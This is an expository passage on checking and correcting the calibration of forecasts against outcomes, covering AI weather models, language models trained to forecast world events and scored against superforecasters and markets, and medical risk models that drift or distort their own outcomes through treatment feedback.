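A skilful model can be poorly calibrated at the point of use, as tests of ECMWF's AIFS show. Lang and colleagues found its ensemble too wide for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, several kilometres up, whereas Kocsis and Baran found it too narrow for wind at stations. ECMWF trained the AIFS on gridded reconstructions of past weather, which combine observations with a physics model. A 30 km grid cell may contain both a ridge and a valley, so an ensemble can describe the cell well and still be too narrow for a single station on the ridge. Adding members doesn't solve this because they all share the model's structural errors, but forecasters can measure those errors by comparing forecasts with local outcomes.

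Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, found a similar but smaller contrast in an AI system that forecasts directly from raw satellite, station and balloon measurements. They checked its 49-member ensemble without post-processing. The rank histograms were nearly flat on the grid, where the two outermost ranks together held 3.1% to 5.5% of the observations one day ahead, depending on the variable, against an ideal of 4%. The histograms were mildly U-shaped at stations, where the two outermost ranks together held 6% to 8% of the temperature observations. The observed wind at stations was below every member in 6.6% of cases one day ahead, against an ideal of 2%.

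Even these station results depended on station outcomes, because the researchers had retrained the system to minimise the CRPS at stations. Before retraining, the spread of the wind forecasts was only 32% to 41% of their typical error, compared with about 100% for a calibrated ensemble. Retraining raised it to at least 74%. Despite its nearly flat histograms, the system was less skilful than the IFS, with a CRPS on the grid that was 71% worse one day ahead, averaged over six variables.

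### Where outcomes are scarce

Extreme weather is rare, so it provides few outcomes, and a correction that works on average can fail on extreme days. If 5% of days are extreme and the observation falls outside the 90% interval on all of them, overall coverage is still 90% as long as the interval contains the observation on about 95% of other days. Asch and colleagues found that uncorrected forecasts had lower coverage on days above the 95th percentile for the time of year, and that their correction improved coverage only slightly for extreme rain. But selecting days by their outcome exaggerates the problem. In a stable climate, a forecaster who always gave the historical range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would be calibrated, even though all of these days would fall outside the range.

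Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided this problem by comparing the number of heat records in 2022 with the number that the forecast probabilities implied. A record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. For every 100 records implied by the three-day forecasts, there were:

- 148 with the raw IFS
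- 72 with the IFS after EMOS correction
- 97 with Google's AI model WeatherNext 2, without correction

The correction turned an underestimate into an overestimate. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution gives too much probability to record heat. They had fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Any one place sets few records in two years, which makes such an error hard to detect.

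Even the outcomes can be uncertain. Two of ECMWF's gridded datasets contain 795,818 and 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. In some comparisons, the choice of dataset changed which model performed better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 stations, and the AI models again outperformed the IFS. Still, about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted.

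Forecasts for places without weather stations can't be checked directly against outcomes. Lakatos tested ways to correct such forecasts by withholding the observations of 30% of German stations. At stations with their own past observations, a local correction using ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) scored 27% better for wind than a neural network trained on all the available stations. At the withheld stations, Lakatos borrowed the EMOS correction of the most similar station, which scored 27% worse than the network and worse than no correction. For temperature, coverage of the 96% interval fell from 97% to 92%. A single EMOS correction for all stations did about as well as the network for wind at the withheld stations, and slightly better for temperature. Where no local outcomes exist, a general correction can therefore be safer than one fitted to another station.

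Model upgrades make past errors less relevant. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of the single-forecast AIFS predicted light rain too often, and that a revised version largely fixed this. A correction fitted to the early version would remove rain that the revised version no longer adds. ECMWF made the single-forecast AIFS operational in February 2025, replaced it that August to fix another rain problem, and upgraded both the IFS and the AIFS ensemble on 12 May 2026. After an upgrade, a 60-day window of past errors in 15-day forecasts still includes some from the old version for about 75 days.

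Weather services can evaluate a new version of a forecasting model sooner by running it on past dates and comparing the results with stored observations. The old outcomes remain valid for the new version because the earlier forecasts didn't influence the weather. For an AI model, the dates must fall outside its training data, or its errors will look too small.

A changing climate creates a similar problem over decades. A sliding window of recent weather can follow gradual warming but contains few extremes. A longer record contains more extremes, but many come from a cooler climate. In a stable climate, the fortieth year of a record has a 1 in 40 chance of being the hottest so far. Warming raises that chance, but a few recent years are not enough data to estimate by how much.

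## Forecasting questions about world events

To check forecasts about elections, wars and company announcements, people have to write questions with definite answers and later decide what the answers were. Wind forecasts don't need this step because weather stations record the wind routinely. AI developers use the outcomes to check, correct and train forecasting systems. The wait for an outcome ranges from less than a day to decades.

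### From a question to a training example

In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI systems whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March. The writer of such a question must specify what counts as a yes, for example whether a confidential draft is enough. Metaculus's standard prompt gives the model these criteria, background, a summary of recent news and the date. The model must consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about before it states a probability.

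A filing would resolve the question as yes on the same day, but it can't resolve as no until the deadline. A person or a program then records the outcome as 1 or 0, which is used to calculate the forecast's Brier score.

Other questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%, so each market provides a forecast to compare with the AI system's, as well as an outcome.

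*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question date, when the forecaster answers, from the resolution date, when the outcome becomes known. The gap between the two dates need not slow down training, because a developer can take a question that has already resolved, show the model only news from before the question date, and score the model's forecast immediately. As with AI weather models, this works only if the outcome is later than the model's training data.

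Using only resolved questions can overrepresent yes outcomes, because a question can resolve yes early but usually can't resolve no until its closing date. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoided this bias in their test set by including only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

### Training with the Brier score as the reward

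Turtel and colleagues trained a language model with 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, a method that developers mainly use for mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely in future. The reward for a forecast p with outcome y is

R = −(p − y)²

The reward is the negative Brier score of a single forecast, so forecasting the true probability gives the highest average reward. However, luck averages out only over many questions.

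Sometimes the model writes an answer with no readable probability. Every forecast earns a reward between −1 and 0, so if these answers earned 0, the model would learn to stop forecasting. Leaving them out of the average would let it skip hard questions. Turtel and colleagues therefore gave them −1 in training, the same as a forecast that is certain and wrong. When they compared the finished models, they used a milder penalty of 0.25, the Brier score of a 50% forecast. The milder penalty would be risky in training, because an overconfident model that usually loses more than 0.25 on some kind of question could improve its reward by leaving out the probability.

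Their first algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same question from each answer's reward, and the standard version then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. This division can push forecasts towards 0 and 1. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model writes two answers, 80% and 90%. The table shows how strongly training favours the 90% answer, with negative numbers where it favours 80%:

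| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Without the division, an answer of 90% loses much more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, compared with 80%, so 80% scores better on average. The division makes the loss and the gain equal in size, so training favors 90%, which scores better than 80% four times out of five. Once the model has moved to 90%, training favors 95% for the same reason. Over a long training run, the forecast can reach 100% even for an event with a 55% chance.

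After training with standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. It gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, although it had described the chance as "almost zero" in its written reasoning. When training omitted GRPO's division step, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the two extreme tenths. The lower figure doesn't prove good calibration, since some events really are nearly certain, but a forecast of exactly 0 for a possible event is a mistake.

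Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or break down into fragments, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text. They also trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order. A model trained on the same questions repeatedly can memorise the outcomes, and the best forecast for a memorised outcome is 0 or 1.

### Results of training on outcomes

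For the final version, Turtel and colleagues used about 100,000 automatically generated questions and 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines. Their most accurate model used the ReMax algorithm, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and combined seven forecasts per question.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions that software generated from news articles. A separate AI model with access to later news determined the outcomes, and the researchers discarded unclear cases. The reward was the logarithmic score, which for a forecast probability p is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does. The researchers limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. A wrong forecast at either limit scores −6.9, which is ten times the penalty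 for a forecast of 50%.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | 14B model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 500 generated | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained on outcomes | 0.226 | 0.170 |
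| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained on outcomes | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Training improved both accuracy and calibration, but the two don't always improve together. OpenAI's o1 was more accurate than the untrained 14B model but slightly worse calibrated. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B lowered its Brier score on the Metaculus questions to 0.239 but raised its ECE to 0.229.

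Part of the remaining ECE is sampling noise. With ten equally full bins and independent questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 on 1,265 questions, 0.05 on 500 and 0.06 on 293. The trained Qwen3-32B's ECE on the generated questions is therefore close to the lowest that could be expected, but the model still seems miscalibrated on the Metaculus ones.

Simple recalibration might have achieved much of this improvement. Correcting the untrained model's Metaculus forecasts bin by bin would have lowered its Brier score by at least the square of its ECE (about 0.047), to 0.200 or less. Training lowered it to 0.179. The calculation favours recalibration because it uses the test outcomes, but it suggests that better calibration explains a large part of the gain. *Future-as-Label* compares training with repeated forecasts and a larger model, but not with recalibration.

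In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on events that had not happened yet. At 20:00 each day, the models searched the web and forecast 500 questions due to resolve the next day. At 20:30 the next evening, software collected the outcomes, calculated the Brier reward (again −1 for an invalid answer) and updated the models. After eight consecutive days, Han and colleagues tested the original models and all the daily versions on the same 500 questions. Brier scores and ECE generally fell as training went on.

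Live training rules out leaked outcomes, but some outcomes arrive late. Over five days of observation, Han and colleagues discarded 35.65% of the questions because software could not find their outcomes on time. Some outcomes were slow to appear on the source website, and others were missing because the event had been postponed or cancelled. If a question asks whether a rocket will launch tomorrow and the launch is postponed, the correct answer is no, and discarding the question removes that answer from the training data. A model trained on the remaining questions could learn that scheduled events almost always happen on time.

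### Correcting forecasts that are too cautious

While standard GRPO made forecasts too extreme, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models often stay too close to 50%. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has several agents search the news and forecast independently, usually ten per question. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among them and searches for evidence to settle these. A formula known as Platt scaling then moves the combined forecast p away from 50%:

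p̂/(1 − p̂) = (p/(1 − p))^√3

The formula changes 60% to 67%, 85% to 95% and 20% to 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. On 498 questions it lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It keeps forecasts in the same order and never merges two different values, so discrimination stays the same and the whole gain comes from calibration.

Alur and colleagues took the exponent √3 from earlier work instead of fitting it to their own outcomes. Fitting the correction to the other questions in the same set gave a Brier score of 0.1071, hardly better than the fixed exponent, and fitting it to an older set of questions gave 0.1104. A fixed exponent is convenient when outcomes are scarce, but this one helps only if the system is too cautious and would make an overconfident system worse. An operator therefore needs at least enough outcomes to tell which way the system errs.

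### AI systems and human forecasters in 2026

The 498 questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Half of the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The p-values for a difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

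AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. On 20 August they held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September they finished first and second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), and no AI had won the Cup before. But the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters a great deal (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

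Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions as teams. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put their summer lead at 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

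ForecastBench and both Metaculus contests rank forecasters by accuracy. A tie doesn't show that people and AI systems are equally well calibrated, because one side could have better calibration and the other better discrimination.

### Objections to the comparisons

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had little opportunity to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier experiments had shown that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

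The complaint about old forecasts mostly doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, because the professionals and bots forecast in the same season. Good Judgment cites the professionals' large leads in those contests as evidence that humans forecast better, but the results from spring and summer 2026 no longer support that argument. However, Metaculus uses the median of the professionals' separate forecasts, so its contest doesn't show how well people forecast after discussing the questions.

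Good Judgment also asks whether AI systems forecast independently or mostly copy market prices. ForecastBench's standard prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market on resolved questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the large number of tests.

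ForecastBench calculates the relevant score from the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. This makes the test stricter than a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, which is how Dominus describes it. On questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so a system that copied the price in its prompt would score worse than the newer price. In a simpler comparison, 69 of 273 leaderboard entries beat the older price, but that count doesn't account for luck.

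Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat even the newer price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out earlier. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, than for Cassi's system. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already at the top of the leaderboard, partly because of its results on the same questions.

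A system can be less accurate than the market and still be well calibrated, since traders may know more. It can also add information that the market price lacks. On 1,610 forecasts for markets with plenty of trading, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a mixture with about two-thirds of the weight on the market scored better than either, at 0.106. Many market prices leave little room for improvement. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and a price of 3% that is exactly right has an expected Brier score of only 0.029.

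A system that copies prices from a well-calibrated prediction market will look well calibrated too, but it can't do this for a question that has no market. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. On its accuracy index, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, they reached 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Anyone who plans to use a forecasting system on questions without markets should therefore test it without prices.

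### What the outcomes leave out

Most of the available feedback concerns the near future. FutureWorld's training questions resolve in a day, and those in *Future-as-Label* resolve within days or weeks. Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes a contest that repeats every two weeks. Long-term questions resolve too slowly for this kind of training. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions for ForecastBench in July 2024, and only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Long-term questions that resolve early also tend to include too many yes answers. Conditional and causal questions may never resolve.

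Some events never become forecasting questions. Han and colleagues take their questions from 72 websites and keep only those that public evidence can resolve, which excludes most events inside companies and families. Good Judgment prefers to collect topics from decision-makers, and objects that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, require little more than a sports database. A system could be well calibrated on such questions but not on a company's question about its own suppliers.

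Ambiguous wording also makes some questions hard to resolve. One ForecastBench question asked whether people would "widely" attribute a disaster costing over $1 billion to an AI cyberattack, and careful judges could disagree about what "widely" means. Metaculus leaves out annulled questions when it compares bots with professionals, so its results apply only to questions with clear answers. If a resolver guesses instead and gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, events with a true probability of 99% will appear to happen only 94% of the time, and a model trained on these outcomes will learn to be too cautious.

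Backtests, which ask a model about past events as though they had not yet happened, can also leak the answer. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leaks through the information a system receives from leaks through its training data. Lee and colleagues blame both kinds of leak, and small samples, for exaggerated claims about AI forecasting in 2024.

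Date filters don't reliably stop leaks, because websites often update old pages. If the question is whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December 2024, a search for an analysis of the shares can return an article that gives the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained some later information. They used another AI model to flag suspicious results, and removing those results changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the model had flagged only 16 of the 25 leaks found in a manual check of 502 search records, so some leaks probably still improve the second score. A live test avoids the problem. On 64 markets still open when the system made its forecasts, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, though 64 outcomes are too few to show which is more accurate.

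Even a backtest without leaks can favour newer models. FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters, notes that a model whose training data ends shortly before the question date knows the recent news better and can search more effectively.

Finally, many forecasts can share an outcome, as they did in the geopolitical tournament. Alur and colleagues' 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 markets, each at five different dates. If n forecasts come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the forecasts are worth about as much as

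n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the 1,610 forecasts are worth about 380. Even that is optimistic, because different markets can depend on the same event.

Han and colleagues reduce the overlap by grouping questions with similar meanings and keeping one from each group. This removes near-duplicates, but the answers to a question about an election and one about a currency can still share a cause. If half of a day's 500 questions depended on one election, a surprise result would push the model's forecasts strongly in one direction, as though it had been wrong about 250 separate events.

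## Medicine, where treatment changes the outcome

Hospitals predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to prevent deaths from it. Unlike a rain forecast, a medical prediction is meant to change what happens next. If a patient stays well after a warning, the warning may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. Even when nobody acts on a prediction, the record of the outcome can be missing or wrong, because most medical outcomes are recorded only if somebody looks for them.

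### From deaths to advice without follow-up

Death within 30 days is about the clearest outcome in medicine. Doctors rarely disagree about whether it happened, and a hospital that checks a death register also learns of patients who died at home.

Laboratory tests can confirm some other events. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, raises the blood level of a waste product called creatinine. The cut-off for diagnosis is a number, so two hospitals can apply the same one. But doctors can't detect a rise in a patient who never has a second blood test, and that patient will appear in the record as healthy.

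Diagnoses such as delirium, dementia and sepsis depend more heavily on people, because someone has to suspect the condition, look for it, interpret the findings and enter a code.

A clinic may never learn the outcome of medical advice. If an AI system tells someone with a headache to rest instead of having a scan, and they don't come back, the clinic can't tell whether they recovered or went to another hospital. Developers can still test such systems on questions with known answers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4, an older language model, took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. A test like this can detect unstable answers, but it can't show whether patients who follow the advice get better.

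### Missed tests and unreliable diagnoses

How often staff look for a condition affects how often they find it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 27 studies of delirium models. The studies used different methods, from nurses' observations to formal rating scales, and some assessed patients more than once a day, so the recorded rate of delirium varied widely.

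Suppose 20 of 100 patients become delirious, and a single check has a 60% chance of detecting each of them. A ward that checks once will record 12 cases on average, and a ward that makes two independent checks will record about 17. A model calibrated on the second ward would seem to overestimate the risk on the first, although the patients are equally ill.

Experts also disagree about the same evidence. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on 52 images, one dissented on 24, two on 13 and three on 11. A radiologist picked at random would therefore disagree with the majority on about 12% of the images. Errors at that rate in a hospital's records would distort calibration much more than a few wrongly resolved forecasting questions: a true risk of 90% would look like 80%, and a true risk of 5% would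 look like 16%. Radiologists may disagree less about ordinary X-rays, since the researchers chose half of these images from those an AI model had classified as pneumonia.

Diagnosis codes add further error. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from the MGH CLAI research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, examined US hospital claims from 2016 to 2018 and found non-specific codes in over 75% of dementia hospitalisations. Some patients first received a code for Alzheimer's disease and later one for unspecified dementia, although nothing suggests that their disease had changed. An operator who used the later code as the outcome would count a correct prediction of Alzheimer's as an error. Recalibrating the model to such codes makes it better at predicting the recorded code rather than the disease.

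Coding also varied with the proportion of rural, Black or Hispanic patients in a county, so a correction fitted in one place may not work in another. The group proposes adjusting each prediction based on how specific and consistent the patient's records are. It has tested this only on synthetic records, so whether it would help real patients is unknown.

Whether a patient counts as having sepsis depends on the definition the hospital chooses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* uses a standard set of clinical criteria, Sepsis-3, and acknowledges that they agree imperfectly with physicians' review of the records. If the two methods find different numbers of cases, a model calibrated to one will be miscalibrated to the other.

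The inputs can also contain traces of the diagnosis. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals have used, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the figure was 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A blood culture tests for infection in the blood, so an order for one shows that a doctor is already worried. A hospital that wants early warnings has to check the predictions made before doctors suspect sepsis.

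### Calibration drift

A model trained on good records can still develop calibration drift as treatments improve, the patient population ages or hospitals change how they enter data.

Medical studies usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, and a hospital that monitors only the AUC will miss this kind of error.

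*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis and colleagues, 2017) shows how far discrimination and calibration can diverge. Davis and colleagues built seven models from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested each on the following nine years. Discrimination held, with AUCs that Van Calster and colleagues put at roughly 0.75, but all seven models overpredicted the risk. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended up overestimating the risk by about a quarter.

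Overprediction grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest (which combines many decision trees) and the neural network. These two also stayed calibrated for more of the admissions. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between methods to changes in how the inputs related to the injury. A flexible model may therefore drift less, but detecting the error in any of the seven models still required knowing which patients developed kidney injury.

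A heart surgery model called EuroSCORE drifted further. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Start (2001) | End (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death in hospital | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted deaths for each actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The model's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Patients' average age rose, which helps explain the higher predictions because age is one of the model's inputs. Meanwhile anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare were improving, and the researchers suggested that this had made surgeons more willing to operate. A doctor who quoted the model's figures in 2011 would have overstated the risk of heart surgery to patients nearly threefold.

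*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The study measured calibration partly by the calibration slope, which compares differences in predicted risk with differences in observed risk on a log-odds scale. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too spread out. With a slope of 0.71, a patient whose predicted odds are ten times another patient's has actual odds only about five times as high.

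| System | Wait for outcomes | Slope: validation, months 0–5, later | AUC: validation, months 0–5, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D: adverse outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

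In systems A and B, the slope clearly fell within six months, while the AUC hardly moved. But calibration doesn't always worsen before discrimination does. System D's AUC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, and its slope fell less than any other system's.

Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened most when inputs were missing or late, for example when laboratory results were still pending when the prediction was made. Changes in patient demographics had little to do with it. These are correlations from four systems at one organisation, and successful treatment may also have lowered the calibration slopes. Systems A and B, whose slopes fell furthest, send warnings to staff who can act within hours. If staff treated high-risk patients successfully, fewer of those patients would have had the predicted event.

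### When a correct alarm looks false

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, blood pressure doesn't fall. The model then seems to have overestimated the risk, and recalibrating it can make the problem worse.

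Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk of septic shock without early treatment. The hospital treats everyone above 40%, and treatment prevents half the cases:

1. The alarm sounds for all 100 patients. Thirty go into shock, so 70 of the alarms look false, although only 40 would have been false without treatment.
2. The operator recalibrates the model to these outcomes, and 60% becomes 30%. That is below the threshold, so the alarm stays silent for the next 100 patients like these.
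3. Without early treatment, 60 of them go into shock.
4. The operator recalibrates again, the prediction returns to 60%, and the cycle starts over.

Every recalibration in this example fits the latest outcomes exactly. The operator mistakenly treats 30% as the patients' risk, but it is their risk if the alarm sounds and doctors respond.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates the same problem with a published model. The researchers assigned an imaginary treatment to some of the untreated patients whom the model had flagged. If one of these patients had suffered the adverse outcome, the treatment prevented it with a set probability. As treatment became more common and more effective, the AUC fell substantially, even though the model's predictions did not change. A hospital that saw only the falling AUC might replace or switch off a model that was saving lives.

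A prediction that leads people to prevent the predicted event is self-defeating. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that patients can also distort the inputs to a model that makes such predictions. If those at high risk of returning to hospital receive extra care after discharge, some patients may exaggerate their symptoms to get it.

Using one model can make another less accurate. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation, based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which acting on models that predict death or kidney injury could impair their later performance and that of other models. For instance, doctors who act on a kidney injury alarm might prevent some deaths that a separate mortality model had predicted. An operator who looked only at how doctors used the mortality model would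 miss the cause of these errors.

### When a prediction makes itself come true

Doctors sometimes withhold scarce, burdensome or apparently futile treatment because a patient's prognosis is poor. The prediction can then cause the death it predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prediction model used this way can harm patients and still show good discrimination.

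Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. A model uses the tumour's growth rate to predict who will live for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most. These patients now die even sooner, which widens the gap between the two groups' survival rates and raises the model's AUC.

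An invented example shows what happens to the other measures. A hospital treats 200 patients, and its model correctly gives 100 of them a 30% risk of death and the other 100 a 70% risk. The hospital then withdraws treatment from similar patients in the 70% group, and deaths in that group rise to 85 in 100. The operator later recalibrates the model to predict 85% for that group instead of 70%.

| | Before use | After withdrawal | After recalibration |
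|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, sicker group | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Deaths among the 100 sicker patients | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Withdrawing treatment kills 15 more patients, yet both the AUC and the Brier score improve. Only the ECE gets worse, and that seems to show that the model was too optimistic. Recalibration removes this last sign of harm and raises the predicted risk of death to 85%, which makes treatment look even more futile.

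The Brier score improves because an 85% death rate is easier to predict than a 70% one. Fybish and Susnjak explain how researchers include this effect in a model's expected loss:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on a case z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases once the model is in use. A developer can reduce this loss by making better predictions or by making patients' outcomes more predictable. If a model predicted a 100% risk of death for some patients, and all of them died because doctors withdrew treatment, its Brier score for those patients would be 0, the best possible. A proper scoring rule rewards honest predictions of whatever happens, but it doesn't measure whether patients are better off.

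Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining could entrench the harm over several years. In their hypothetical example, a model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance is at least 10%. The transplant patients don't receive it and die, and the retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the hospital's data can't show that such patients would now benefit, because none of them receives it.

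Even when a prognosis was right, the outcome doesn't show that it was. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For example, a patient who would have died even with treatment may die because doctors withdrew it. The record would look the same if treatment would have saved the patient, so doctors can't learn from it which of their predictions were mistaken.

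*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and using data from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This should slow the cycle, but it leaves fewer outcomes to learn from. Doctors may also have continued treatment because those patients seemed stronger, in which case their survival would exaggerate the benefit of treatment for other patients.

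### Why a useful model loses calibration

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then using it has not changed how often the predicted event happens in any group of patients.

In their setting, patients fall into two groups and the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. With the model, it treats only one of the groups. Write f(x) for the predicted risk in group x, and P₀ and P₁ for the observed frequency before and after deployment. Calibration at both times means

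P₀(x) = f(x) and P₁(x) = f(x)

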